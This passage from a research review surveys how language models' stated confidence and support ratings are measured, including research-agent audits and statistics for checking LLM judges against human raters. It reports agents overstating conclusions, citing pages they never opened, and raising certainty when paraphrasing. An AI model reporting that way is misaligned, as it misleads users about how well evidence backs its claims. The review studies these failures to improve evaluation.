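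A probe learns from labelled answers, and it may rely on cues, such as the topic, that the model doesn't use when it rates itself. These results therefore don't mean that the model has an accurate confidence score that it doesn't report.

Training can bring the written number closer to what the probes measure. Cacioli had the model answer each question ten times and trained it to state a confidence based on how many answers were right. The preregistered version failed because it used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly every target was 95%. Adding the other questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. This second version was exploratory. The confidence the model stated was almost always 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

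Written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence score more sensible. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing certain phrases in a model's reasoning changes its confidence, so wording alone affects the score. Yet expressions of doubt may not affect it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a model that hesitated six times while reasoning about an image, reached a wrong answer and still rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

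### Whether models act on their confidence

If a model's stated confidence were only text, it would probably not predict what the model does in a separate prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. Four models first had to answer every question, and later got the same questions with the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

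The token probability of the first answer, rescaled to match actual accuracy, predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. Adding the model's stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers. This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects something that also affects the model's decisions. The finding may not hold for every model, because the researchers excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of the questions.

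To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, they steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering direction came from comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it preferred one only weakly, so it may capture a tendency to abstain as well as a lack of confidence. That would make the large effect less surprising.

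In a further test, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o followed this instruction only loosely. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it should have answered, but it abstained about half the time. If a system uses a cut-off for support scores, applying it in software is safer than relying on the model to apply it.

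### From recalled facts to supplied evidence

Most of these results come from open models giving short factual answers from memory. Like the tests against known answers, they don't show whether a model can assess how well the observations in its prompt support a claim.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying this. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions about future events using news articles in its prompt, and gives a probability that its answer is right. The researchers compared this probability with the predictions of probes trained on the outcomes, and did the same for two general-purpose models.

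| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the forecaster, the probe separated right from wrong answers no better than the stated number did, so its only advantage was in the level of the scores. Rescaling the stated numbers using the same outcomes might have worked as well. In a separate test on maths problems, with a model trained to give calibrated confidence, rescaled stated numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

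Sarfati and colleagues also removed single articles from the evidence, which moved the forecaster's stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. The researchers interpret this as the article influencing the forecast without the influence showing in the reasoning. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because each probability was an average of only three runs. When the researchers instead added a fabricated article, the model adopted its content on about 84% of questions and nearly always cited it. The stated probability therefore depends on the supplied text, but little on the text's quality.

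In a larger version of the forecaster, confidence stated after reasoning was almost the same as confidence stated without it (correlation 0.90). As in Gemma, much of the assessment seems to form early.

The probes in this study predict whether a forecast is right, not whether the articles support it. The two may overlap considerably, since the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could do well partly by detecting whether the articles contain the answer, which is closer to measuring support, but the study doesn't separate support from correctness.

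A study of support scores could run the fixed-claim test on the activations of an open model. People would label how well each set of observations supports the claim, and researchers would read the activations at the end of the claim, before any request for a score. A probe would then have to distinguish supported from unsupported copies of the same claim, so it couldn't separate them by how plausible the claim is.

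The decisive step would be to take the activations from the end of a well-supported copy and insert them into an unsupported copy. Because both copies contain the same claim, a higher score would have to come from what the model had computed about the observations. For comparison, researchers would insert activations from a different claim that is plausible but unsupported. If those raised the score just as much, the score would reflect plausibility instead of support. Repeating the test with claims from another model would show whether authorship changes the internal assessment or only the score the model writes.

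## Audits of research agents' reports

Research agents are language models that search the web and write reports with citations. They rarely score how well the evidence supports their claims, but their wording also indicates how strong the support is. "The drug prevents strokes" implies stronger evidence than "the drug may prevent strokes." An audit can treat such wording as an implicit rating and compare it with the cited sources.

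Medical reviewers have explicit rules for matching a claim's wording to its evidence. Under Cochrane EPOC's *How to report the effects of an intervention*, they should write that a treatment "leads to" an outcome only if the certainty of the evidence is high, and otherwise add a word like "probably" or "may". The guidance acknowledges that these words mean different things to different people. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that matching a claim to its evidence can require changing its scope or content as well as hedging it. For instance, if the only trial enrolled men over 60, "the drug may prevent strokes" is still too broad.

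A model's hedges can indicate how likely its answers are to be right. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model's answers from memory were right 80% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 42% when it wrote something like "likely", and 28% when it wrote that it was unsure. But 67% of its answers contained no hedge.

Models often change the certainty of a text even when they only rephrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and task, between 12.5% and 75% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original, and most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the model stated it as the definite one. A model judged the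 certainty of the sentences, because people agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The judge was closer to the consensus of 129 people than the average person was.

Summaries also tend to omit limits on a claim's scope. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that the odds of an overly broad generalization were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in human ones.

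### How SmoothScore grades a conclusion

Research agents have a harder task because they draw conclusions from many documents that may disagree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls overstatement in their reports "smoothing", since the agent smooths over disagreements and exceptions in its sources. Their method, SmoothScore, compares a report's main conclusions with the full text of the documents it cites.

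One of their examples concerns two ways of building models that handle both text and images. An image-token model turns a picture into a sequence of symbols and predicts them one after another, like words. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, produces a picture by gradually removing noise. GPT-5.6 Luna, asked which approach was more promising, concluded that image tokens appeared "more promising than a Stable-Diffusion-centered architecture" as a route to a single general-purpose model. SmoothScore processes this claim as follows:

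1. GPT-5-mini extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words and with their hedges. The claim about image tokens is one of them.
2. GPT-5-mini searches each cited document twice, once for evidence that supports the claim and once for anything a sceptical reader would raise against it. The first search finds that people preferred pictures from Emu3, an image-token model, to those from SDXL, a diffusion model. The second finds a table in the Emu3 paper in which Emu3 scores lower than SDXL on a benchmark called GenEval.
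3. GPT-5-mini groups the evidence by aspect, meaning the part of the claim it bears on. Both findings about Emu3 go under performance and efficiency. Another aspect is how well each approach fits the way language models are trained.
4. GPT-5 reads the claim and the grouped evidence, and determines the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence.

A score of 1 means the claim needs no change, and 2 means it needs an added caveat. A 3 means its scope, certainty or comparison has to change. A 4 means its conclusion has to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and a 5 means the conclusion has to be replaced. The image-token claim scored 4. The documents showed that image tokens were a viable and fast-improving approach, but several studies found that diffusion or hybrid models scaled better and needed less computing power.

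The judge's instructions forbid deciding by counting items. Another claim was that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers would become "a mainstream component" of training reasoning models. The searches found 61 items for it and 77 against it, but it scored only 2. Most of the objections were about where the method fails or costs too much, and a method with such limits can still become mainstream.

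The extraction step may make some claims look more overstated than they are, because its prompt tells the model to remove phrases like "according to" and "studies show", which Belem and colleagues list among the signals of how certain a text is. If a report said "According to one study, X outperforms Y", SmoothScore would grade "X outperforms Y", which is a stronger claim.

### Results for seven agents

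Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven agents on 125 questions from four datasets, all of which require combining many sources. Four of the agents were general models with web search, and three were specialised research systems, including the open systems DR Tulu and QUEST. The table shows each agent's lowest and highest results across the four datasets. A claim counts as materially overstated if it scores 3 or more, and severely overstated if it scores 4 or 5.

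| Agent | Materially overstated | Severely overstated | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | under 1% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | not available |

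Every agent overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every dataset. Some of these conclusions combined findings that nobody had tested together. For example, one report described three techniques that each make a model more efficient, and concluded that using all three would keep a very large model fast. The report cited no test of the combination, and each technique has drawbacks. Other conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the study, or used overly certain language such as "definitively proves".

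Gemini Deep Research also cited the most documents, between 31 and 49 per report on average, compared with 9 to 20 for Luna and Sol. This could bias the audit, because each extra document is another place to find an objection. But among reports by the same agent, the number of documents cited barely correlated with the score (0.03), so it probably isn't the main reason for Gemini's result.

### Rating evidence the agent hasn't read

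Most agents cited pages they had never opened. On ResearcherBench, the largest of the four datasets, Luna opened 19% of the 496 pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2% of 1,458. Luna worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5's figure counts only pages it retrieved in full. Its search tool also returns encrypted page content, so the researchers couldn't see how much of each page it received that way.

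QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, but 55% of its claims were still materially overstated. QUEST never receives the full pages. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, reads them and returns only extracts relevant to what QUEST was looking for, which could easily leave out the qualifications.

To test whether reading helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions. In some runs, the agent received the full text of the documents its first report had cited, with web search turned off. In some, the agent was also told in the prompt to match its conclusions to the evidence. It had to state the conditions under which a result was shown, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly justified it. The table shows the share of claims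 that were materially overstated.

| Setup | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked better when the agent had the full text of the documents. They lowered Luna's share by 4 percentage points without the full text and by 11 with it, and Sonnet 5's share by 17 points without it and by 26 with it.

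A request for a support score has the same problem as these instructions, because the model can only judge the text it has. A snippet may contain a study's main result without the limitations given ten pages later. A model given only the snippet can accurately rate how well it supports a claim and still overrate the document's support for that claim. Asking the model to be more careful may lower all its scores, but it can't identify which claims deserve lower ones. A system that uses support scores should therefore record whether the model opened the source, which software can do without relying on the model's account.

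Reading the full documents isn't enough either. On its own, it reduced overstatement by only 6 to 10 points. This fits the finding by Belem and colleagues that models raise the certainty of even a single sentence given in the prompt. When the prompt explicitly asked models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases became about equally common, but around 40% of the outputs still changed it.

Giving the agent both the documents and the instructions can change a report's conclusion as well as its tone. One report advised that, when an AI model learns new tasks, the protection of its old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". This advice scored 4, because the cited documents included evidence that freezing parts of the model works. With both, the agent listed freezing among several good options, which scored 1. The first version rejected an approach that the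 second recommends, although Singha Roy and colleagues describe the takeaway as unchanged.

A report could also get low scores by making only vague claims, since "X can work" is hard to overstate. The study didn't measure whether the rewritten reports were as useful as the originals. In a separate test, however, the agents revised their original reports using only the evidence that SmoothScore had collected. The reports' scores on expert-written grading criteria rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. These gains were about as large as those from revising with the full documents, or larger, although the agents used only a fifth to a tenth as much text. A list of the evidence for and against a claim may therefore help a support rater too.

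Hedges help readers only if they are on the statements that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI partner's statements. When the researchers hedged all the incorrect statements and no others, acceptance of incorrect statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, 31% of them were on correct statements, and acceptance of those statements fell from 87% to 49%.

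### Whether the judge is right

SmoothScore checked the judge by having two of its authors score 73 claims without knowing which agent had written them. The two annotators gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched the first annotator 56% of the time. Nearly all the differences were a single point.

The judge's flags are less reliable than this suggests. The first annotator agreed with 62% of its "materially overstated" labels. If that rate held for all of Luna's claims on ResearcherBench, a person would confirm about 18 of the 29 percentage points, but might also find overstated claims that the judge missed. *GANDR* (2026), an audit of citations in legal answers, found a similar difference between flagging and grading. Its model checker flagged 88% of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, but often disagreed with them about what was wrong (a kappa of 0.275).

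Another concern is that judges can favour work from their own model family. The judge, GPT-5, comes from OpenAI, as do Luna and Sol, the two agents with the best scores. Singha Roy and colleagues also report how two outside models scored the same 73 claims from three agents, which allows a partial check. The table shows the average scores, where lower means less overstatement.

| Scored by | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
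|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

Family preference can explain very little of Luna's lead over the other two agents. GPT-5 scored Luna better than the annotator did and the other two worse, but the outside judges showed almost the same pattern. Compared with the annotator, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each exaggerated Luna's lead by about 0.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so by about 0.5. For example, the gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research was 0.75 points for the annotator and at least 1.33 for every judge.

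The check included no Claude agent, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 compares OpenAI's agents with Anthropic's fairly. The outside judges also seem to have worked from the evidence GPT-5-mini collected, in which case any bias at that stage would affect all three judges.

### Audits of citations and conflicting sources

Other audits check individual citations instead of overall conclusions. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. In the commercial models' reports, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but a model judge found that only 39% to 77% of citations supported the specific facts in the text. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that a claim is well supported.

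The method may make the citations look worse than they are. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may belong to only some of them. The relevance check also used only 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check did the same, it would have missed any support further down.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, rated the balance and tone of answers to debate questions. In August 2025, 95% of the answers from Copilot's Think Deeper mode gave only one side, but none of those had the most confident tone on a five-point scale. Checking only for hedges would therefore miss answers that sound cautious but leave out the opposing evidence.

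In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three smaller models passages that disagreed about a contentious topic and had them write short reports. About half of the claims in the reports had at least one passage supporting them and another contradicting them. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts hardly changed that share. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 54% to 56%.

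This seems to contradict the result of the SmoothScore intervention, but part of the difference may come from how the two methods divide a report. ConflictScore splits it into very small claims, so "A found a benefit, but B found none" can become two claims, each contradicted by the other's source. SmoothScore would keep the sentence whole and could give it a 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have produced more such sentences.

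None of these methods detects a one-sided choice of sources. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that every citation in a report can be accurate even when the cited documents don't represent the available evidence. Finding such errors requires an outside standard, such as Cochrane's systematic reviews, which aim to cover all the relevant studies on a medical question. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared the conclusions of three research agents with these reviews. Depending on the agent and the test setting, between 55% and 75% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the reviews contradicted.

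## Checking scores against human raters

The most direct way to test a support score is to have people rate the same claims from the same observations. Researchers have made similar comparisons using scientific papers, citations and search results. The results depend on the human raters as well as the models, because raters often disagree with one another and sometimes overlook evidence.

### Ratings of scientific papers

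*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares experts and models on 24 papers about a possible viral cause of breast cancer. Three experts assessed each paper without seeing the models' answers. Both the experts and the models rated the strength of each paper's evidence from 1 to 5. The experts agreed with each other more closely on strength than on the paper's reliability, and most of the models' ratings were within one point of the experts' consensus. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to rate the evidence slightly higher than the experts did, and GPT-5 slightly lower.

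The Gemini models were much more lenient than GPT-5 or the experts when judging which of ten criteria for a cancer-causing microbe a paper met. GPT-5's scores, like the experts', were mostly between 0 and 4. The two Gemini models gave 8 and 10 out of 10 to a paper that only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates. They had understood the paper but treated indirect evidence as direct.

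The study concludes that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were indistinguishable from experts, but its test can easily miss a difference. The test adds a model to the three experts and checks whether the average agreement between pairs of raters falls. Three of the six pairs contain only experts, so if the model agrees with experts less than they agree with each other, the average falls by only half the gap. For example, if experts matched each other 80% of the time and the model matched them 60% of the time, the average would fall only to 70%.

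*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied overstatement in machine-learning papers. Eight open models scored 10,641 claims from the papers' abstracts and introductions against evidence from the rest of each paper, on a scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Two PhD-level raters then assessed 30 claims from across the range of scores. Their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha.

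That is hard to interpret because James and colleagues don't report how well the two people agreed with each other, or whether the models were too strict or too lenient. The models also produced many of their scores after reading peer reviews of the papers. Reading a review raised a score by 0.028 on average, which may mean the models were slightly too lenient without one. Low scores mostly rose and high scores mostly fell. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when they are measured again.

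### Ratings of citations and search results

The largest comparison is in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence, and GPT-4o judged the same pairs. The assessors rated 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's label and another 4,165, on different topics, after seeing it.

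| Condition | Rater | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | People | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| From scratch | GPT-4o | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o's label shown | People | 44% | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-4o's label shown | GPT-4o | 49% | 32% | 19% |

When people rated from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. Chance agreement would be 34% given the proportions in the table, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient and chose "no support" about half as often as people did.

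Human error explains some of this apparent leniency. Another person re-rated 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among the pairs rated from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seem to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes rated a sentence as partly supported when it only shared a theme with the passage. If the independent rater was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the assessors about 70%. Both estimates depend on one person's judgement.

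Newer judges agree with people more often, and some are stricter than people. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a DeepSeek model rated whether 70 quotations supported clinical claims. Kappa was 0.85 between the two people, and 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each person. The model disagreed with a person's rating 14 times, and each time it rated the support lower.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three language-model judges with two human annotators, who each labelled about 100 claims. The judges agreed with the annotators 80% to 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator considered supported and missed six that the annotator considered unsupported. Grok 4.1 Fast had six false alarms and 14 misses. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

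Small models can give scores that are far too high. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which rated passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Compared with existing human labels, the models rated 45% to 67% of passages too high and only 5% to 12% too low. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.09 and 0.24. The models' confidence, measured by token probability, was about as high when they wrongly accepted a passage as when they rightly accepted one, so a confidence cut-off wouldn't have removed the errors.

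Relevance is a weaker standard than support, because a passage can be about a claim without backing it up. But a rater that mistakes a shared topic for relevance will probably also mistake it for support.

The same models were better at comparing passages. Yu and colleagues showed them pairs of passages in both orders and had them choose the more relevant passage each time. Their two choices contradicted each other for 24% to 45% of pairs, and were right for 85% to 93% of the rest. Random choices would contradict each other for half the pairs and be right for half of the rest. A small model may therefore be more useful for ranking claims than for scoring them one by one.

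Averages can also make a judge look better than it is on individual claims. In the 2025 round of the citation exercise, Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B ranked the competing systems much as NIST's assessors did, but its scores for single topics varied more. In a separate task on relevance, even the best automatic raters matched human labels only 30% to 34% of the time. Errors on single items can cancel out when researchers average over a whole system, but that doesn't help an assistant deciding whether to act on one claim.

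### Designing a check

Before recruiting raters, researchers need to decide whether the raters will judge support or truth. To judge support, raters need exactly the observations the model had. If the model read only a transcript of a screenshot, showing raters the screenshot itself would test the transcription as well as the model's rating. To judge truth, raters need information beyond the observations, such as the user's own knowledge, which participants relied on in GUM's email study. With both labels, researchers can tell whether a false claim scored high because the model misjudged the evidence or because the evidence was misleading.

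Raters should assess one claim at a time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human labels for whole summaries can misrepresent the individual sentences. For the paper's own check, an annotator labelled 492 sentences separately as faithful, unfaithful or unclear, without seeing the models' verdicts or the existing labels.

The results from NIST's assessors show why raters shouldn't see the model's score. They agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its label, and kappa rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. The topics differed between the two conditions, and seeing the label may have helped some assessors notice text they would have missed. But they may also have accepted GPT-4o's mistakes, so the 72% isn't independent evidence that GPT-4o was right. Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote a claim, or whether a person wrote it, because their opinion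 of the author could affect the rating.

The sample should include claims from every score band. If 90% of claims score 0.8 or more, a random sample of 100 will contain only about 10 with lower scores. *Verifiable by Construction* instead took 30 quotations that the judge had labelled fully supported, 30 it had labelled partially supported and 10 it had labelled neither. The first annotator agreed with 30, 26 and 8 of these labels respectively, or 91% overall.

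That average describes the sample, not the judge's usual performance. To estimate the latter, researchers weight each band's result by its share of all claims. If 90% of all quotations were in the top group, 8% in the middle and 2% at the bottom, overall agreement would be

0.90 × 30/30 + 0.08 × 26/30 + 0.02 × 8/10 = 98.5%.

At least two people should rate the same claims independently, though one of them can rate just a subset. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and another labelled 100 of those. Researchers can also include a few claims whose support they already know, for example by removing the only evidence for a claim. This can reveal raters who skim the evidence or answer from memory.

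### How much agreement to expect

If people often disagree about a set of claims, a model can't agree closely with all of those people. It therefore makes sense to judge how well the model agrees with people against how well people agree with each other, but agreement between people has to be measured carefully.

The same raw agreement can produce different values of kappa. If two raters agree on 80% of claims and each calls 75% of them supported, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so kappa is 0.47. If each rater calls half of the claims supported, the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. A low kappa can therefore reflect the mix of claims as well as the quality of the raters, so a report should give raw agreement, kappa and the share of each label.

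For the breast cancer papers, at least two of the three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* attributes the low alpha to the small number of raters per question and uses its own measures instead. But the 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because if three people chose at random among four answers, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time.

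Another common mistake is to compare the model with a majority label and people with each other. Suppose three people each judge support correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of claims. Their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time, so a model that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority on

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74% of claims.

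The model seems better than a person, at 74% against 68%, although it is exactly as accurate.

The remedy is to hold out one person at a time and compare that person with the combined label of the others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for three sets of ratings of code, code summaries and descriptions of code changes. The best model judges from the original studies all did worse overall than a held-out person. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges.

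Some models appeared to beat people on items that people disagreed about, partly because of how researchers select such items. If a panel's ratings are far apart, its members agree poorly with each other, while an outsider's rating is likely to be closer to the middle. He and colleagues found the same apparent advantage when they put a person in the model's role on the code summaries. Holding one rater out works best with at least four raters per item, because holding out one of three leaves two, and the median of two ratings is hardly more reliable than a single rating.

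A model can also agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other and still be a poor rater. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one task was to code whether a model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge model and a person, and 0.54 between two people. The paper infers that much of the difficulty lies in the coding scheme. However, in the cases where both people chose the same code, which should have been easier, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the only question was whether the model had kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the people's shared answer 85.2% of the time, so it mostly had trouble with the finer distinctions.

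Researchers should therefore also report how the model does on claims where people agree. They should check the wording of the rating scale too, because evidential support was among the codes that the two people in this study applied least consistently.

### How many claims to check

A perfect result on a small sample doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. If 20 of 20 top-scored claims are correct, an error rate of up to 14% is still possible at 95% confidence, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 claims without a mistake, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. If 57 of 60 claims are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share correct is about 86% to 98%.

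These figures assume the claims are independent. Claims about the same person often aren't, because one misread email can lead to several false claims. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, and the sample has ten claims about each of six people, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The 60 claims are then worth only about 32 independent ones. With three claims about each of 20 people, they would be worth 50.

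Overall accuracy can hide errors that mostly go in one direction. The table shows an invented check in which a model and a group of human raters judged 200 claims.

| | People: supported | People: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Model: supported | 136 | 26 |
| Model: not supported | 4 | 34 |

The model and the human raters agree on 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. But the model accepts 26 of the 60 claims that the raters consider unsupported, a false-accept rate of 43%. It rejects 4 of the 140 claims that they consider supported, a false-reject rate of 3%. The false-accept rate matters most for an assistant that acts on accepted claims.

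In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short science answers contained each of ten statements. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known without human raters. The model got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the missing statements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 statements accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

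The equivalent for support scores is to report errors separately for each score band and each type of claim. A model that is reliable on plain facts, such as where someone works, may do badly on habits and motives, and a test made up mostly of plain facts would hide this.

### Recalibrating scores

If the scores rank claims in roughly the right order but are too high or too low, a sample of claims labelled by people can be used to correct them. The simplest method groups the scores into bands and replaces each score with the share of labelled claims in its band that people judged supported. This table shows an invented example with 50 labelled claims per band.

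| Model's score | Share people call supported | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

People called claims scored 0.6 supported slightly less often than claims scored 0.4, probably by chance. Isotonic regression fits the closest set of values that never falls as the score rises. Here it merges the two bands and gives both a value of 0.28, because people called 28 of their combined 100 claims supported. With more labels and more distinct scores, it works without fixed bands.

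Recalibration can't add information that the scores lack, so two claims with the same score still have the same score afterwards. For example, the claims scored 0.8 might be half plain facts and half motives, with human raters judging 90% of the facts but only 30% of the motives to be supported. Recalibration would then give all of these claims a score of 0.60, which is wrong for both kinds. Fitting a separate curve for each kind would fix this but would need more labels.

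The result also needs testing on other claims. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model ratings used in research on AI and occupations, found that isotonic regression removed the errors in the ratings' overall level. But it notes that if researchers fit and check the curve on the same labels, the remaining average error is zero by construction.

### Estimating support across unlabelled claims

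Prediction-powered inference estimates what share of a large collection of claims is supported, without correcting each score. It combines model verdicts on the whole collection with human labels for a random sample. In the form given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is the share of the whole collection that the model marks as supported, minus the model's average error on the labelled claims.

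Take the 200 claims from the earlier table as a random sample, and suppose the model calls 80% of another 5,000 claims supported. In the sample, it called 162 claims supported and people called 140 supported, so its average error is 22/200, or 0.11. The corrected share is

0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69.

The human labels alone give an estimate of 70%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 76%. The corrected estimate has an interval of 64% to 74%, about as narrow as 290 human labels alone would give. The model's 5,000 verdicts therefore add about as much precision as 90 more human labels, a useful but modest gain.

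The gain depends on how much the model's errors vary from claim to claim. In this example, their variance is 0.138, compared with 0.21 for the human labels. If the errors varied more than the labels, the correction would make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* reports that when a model's verdicts correlated only weakly with people's, the full correction raised the standard deviation of the estimates to as much as 1.8 times the human-only figure. A refined version, which gives the model's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, prevented most of this loss of precision but brought little benefit, with standard deviations between 0.96 and 1.02 times the human-only figure.

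The method also needs enough labels to estimate the average error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels. The paper's software requires at least 15 labels to report a result, but the interval from 15 labels will usually be wide.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes another approach, which corrects the model's share using its error rates. If a is the false-accept rate, r the false-reject rate and p the share the model calls supported, the true share is

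(p − a) / (1 − a − r).

For the same example, this is (0.80 − 0.433) / (1 − 0.433 − 0.029), or 68%. The formula is useful when the mix of claims changes but the model's error rates don't. Suppose only 40% of the claims in a new collection are supported. With the same error rates, the model would call 65% of them supported. Subtracting the old average error of 0.11 would give 54%, while the formula gives the correct 40%. However, the error rates may change too, for example if the new claims are harder to judge.

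### When raters disagree for good reason

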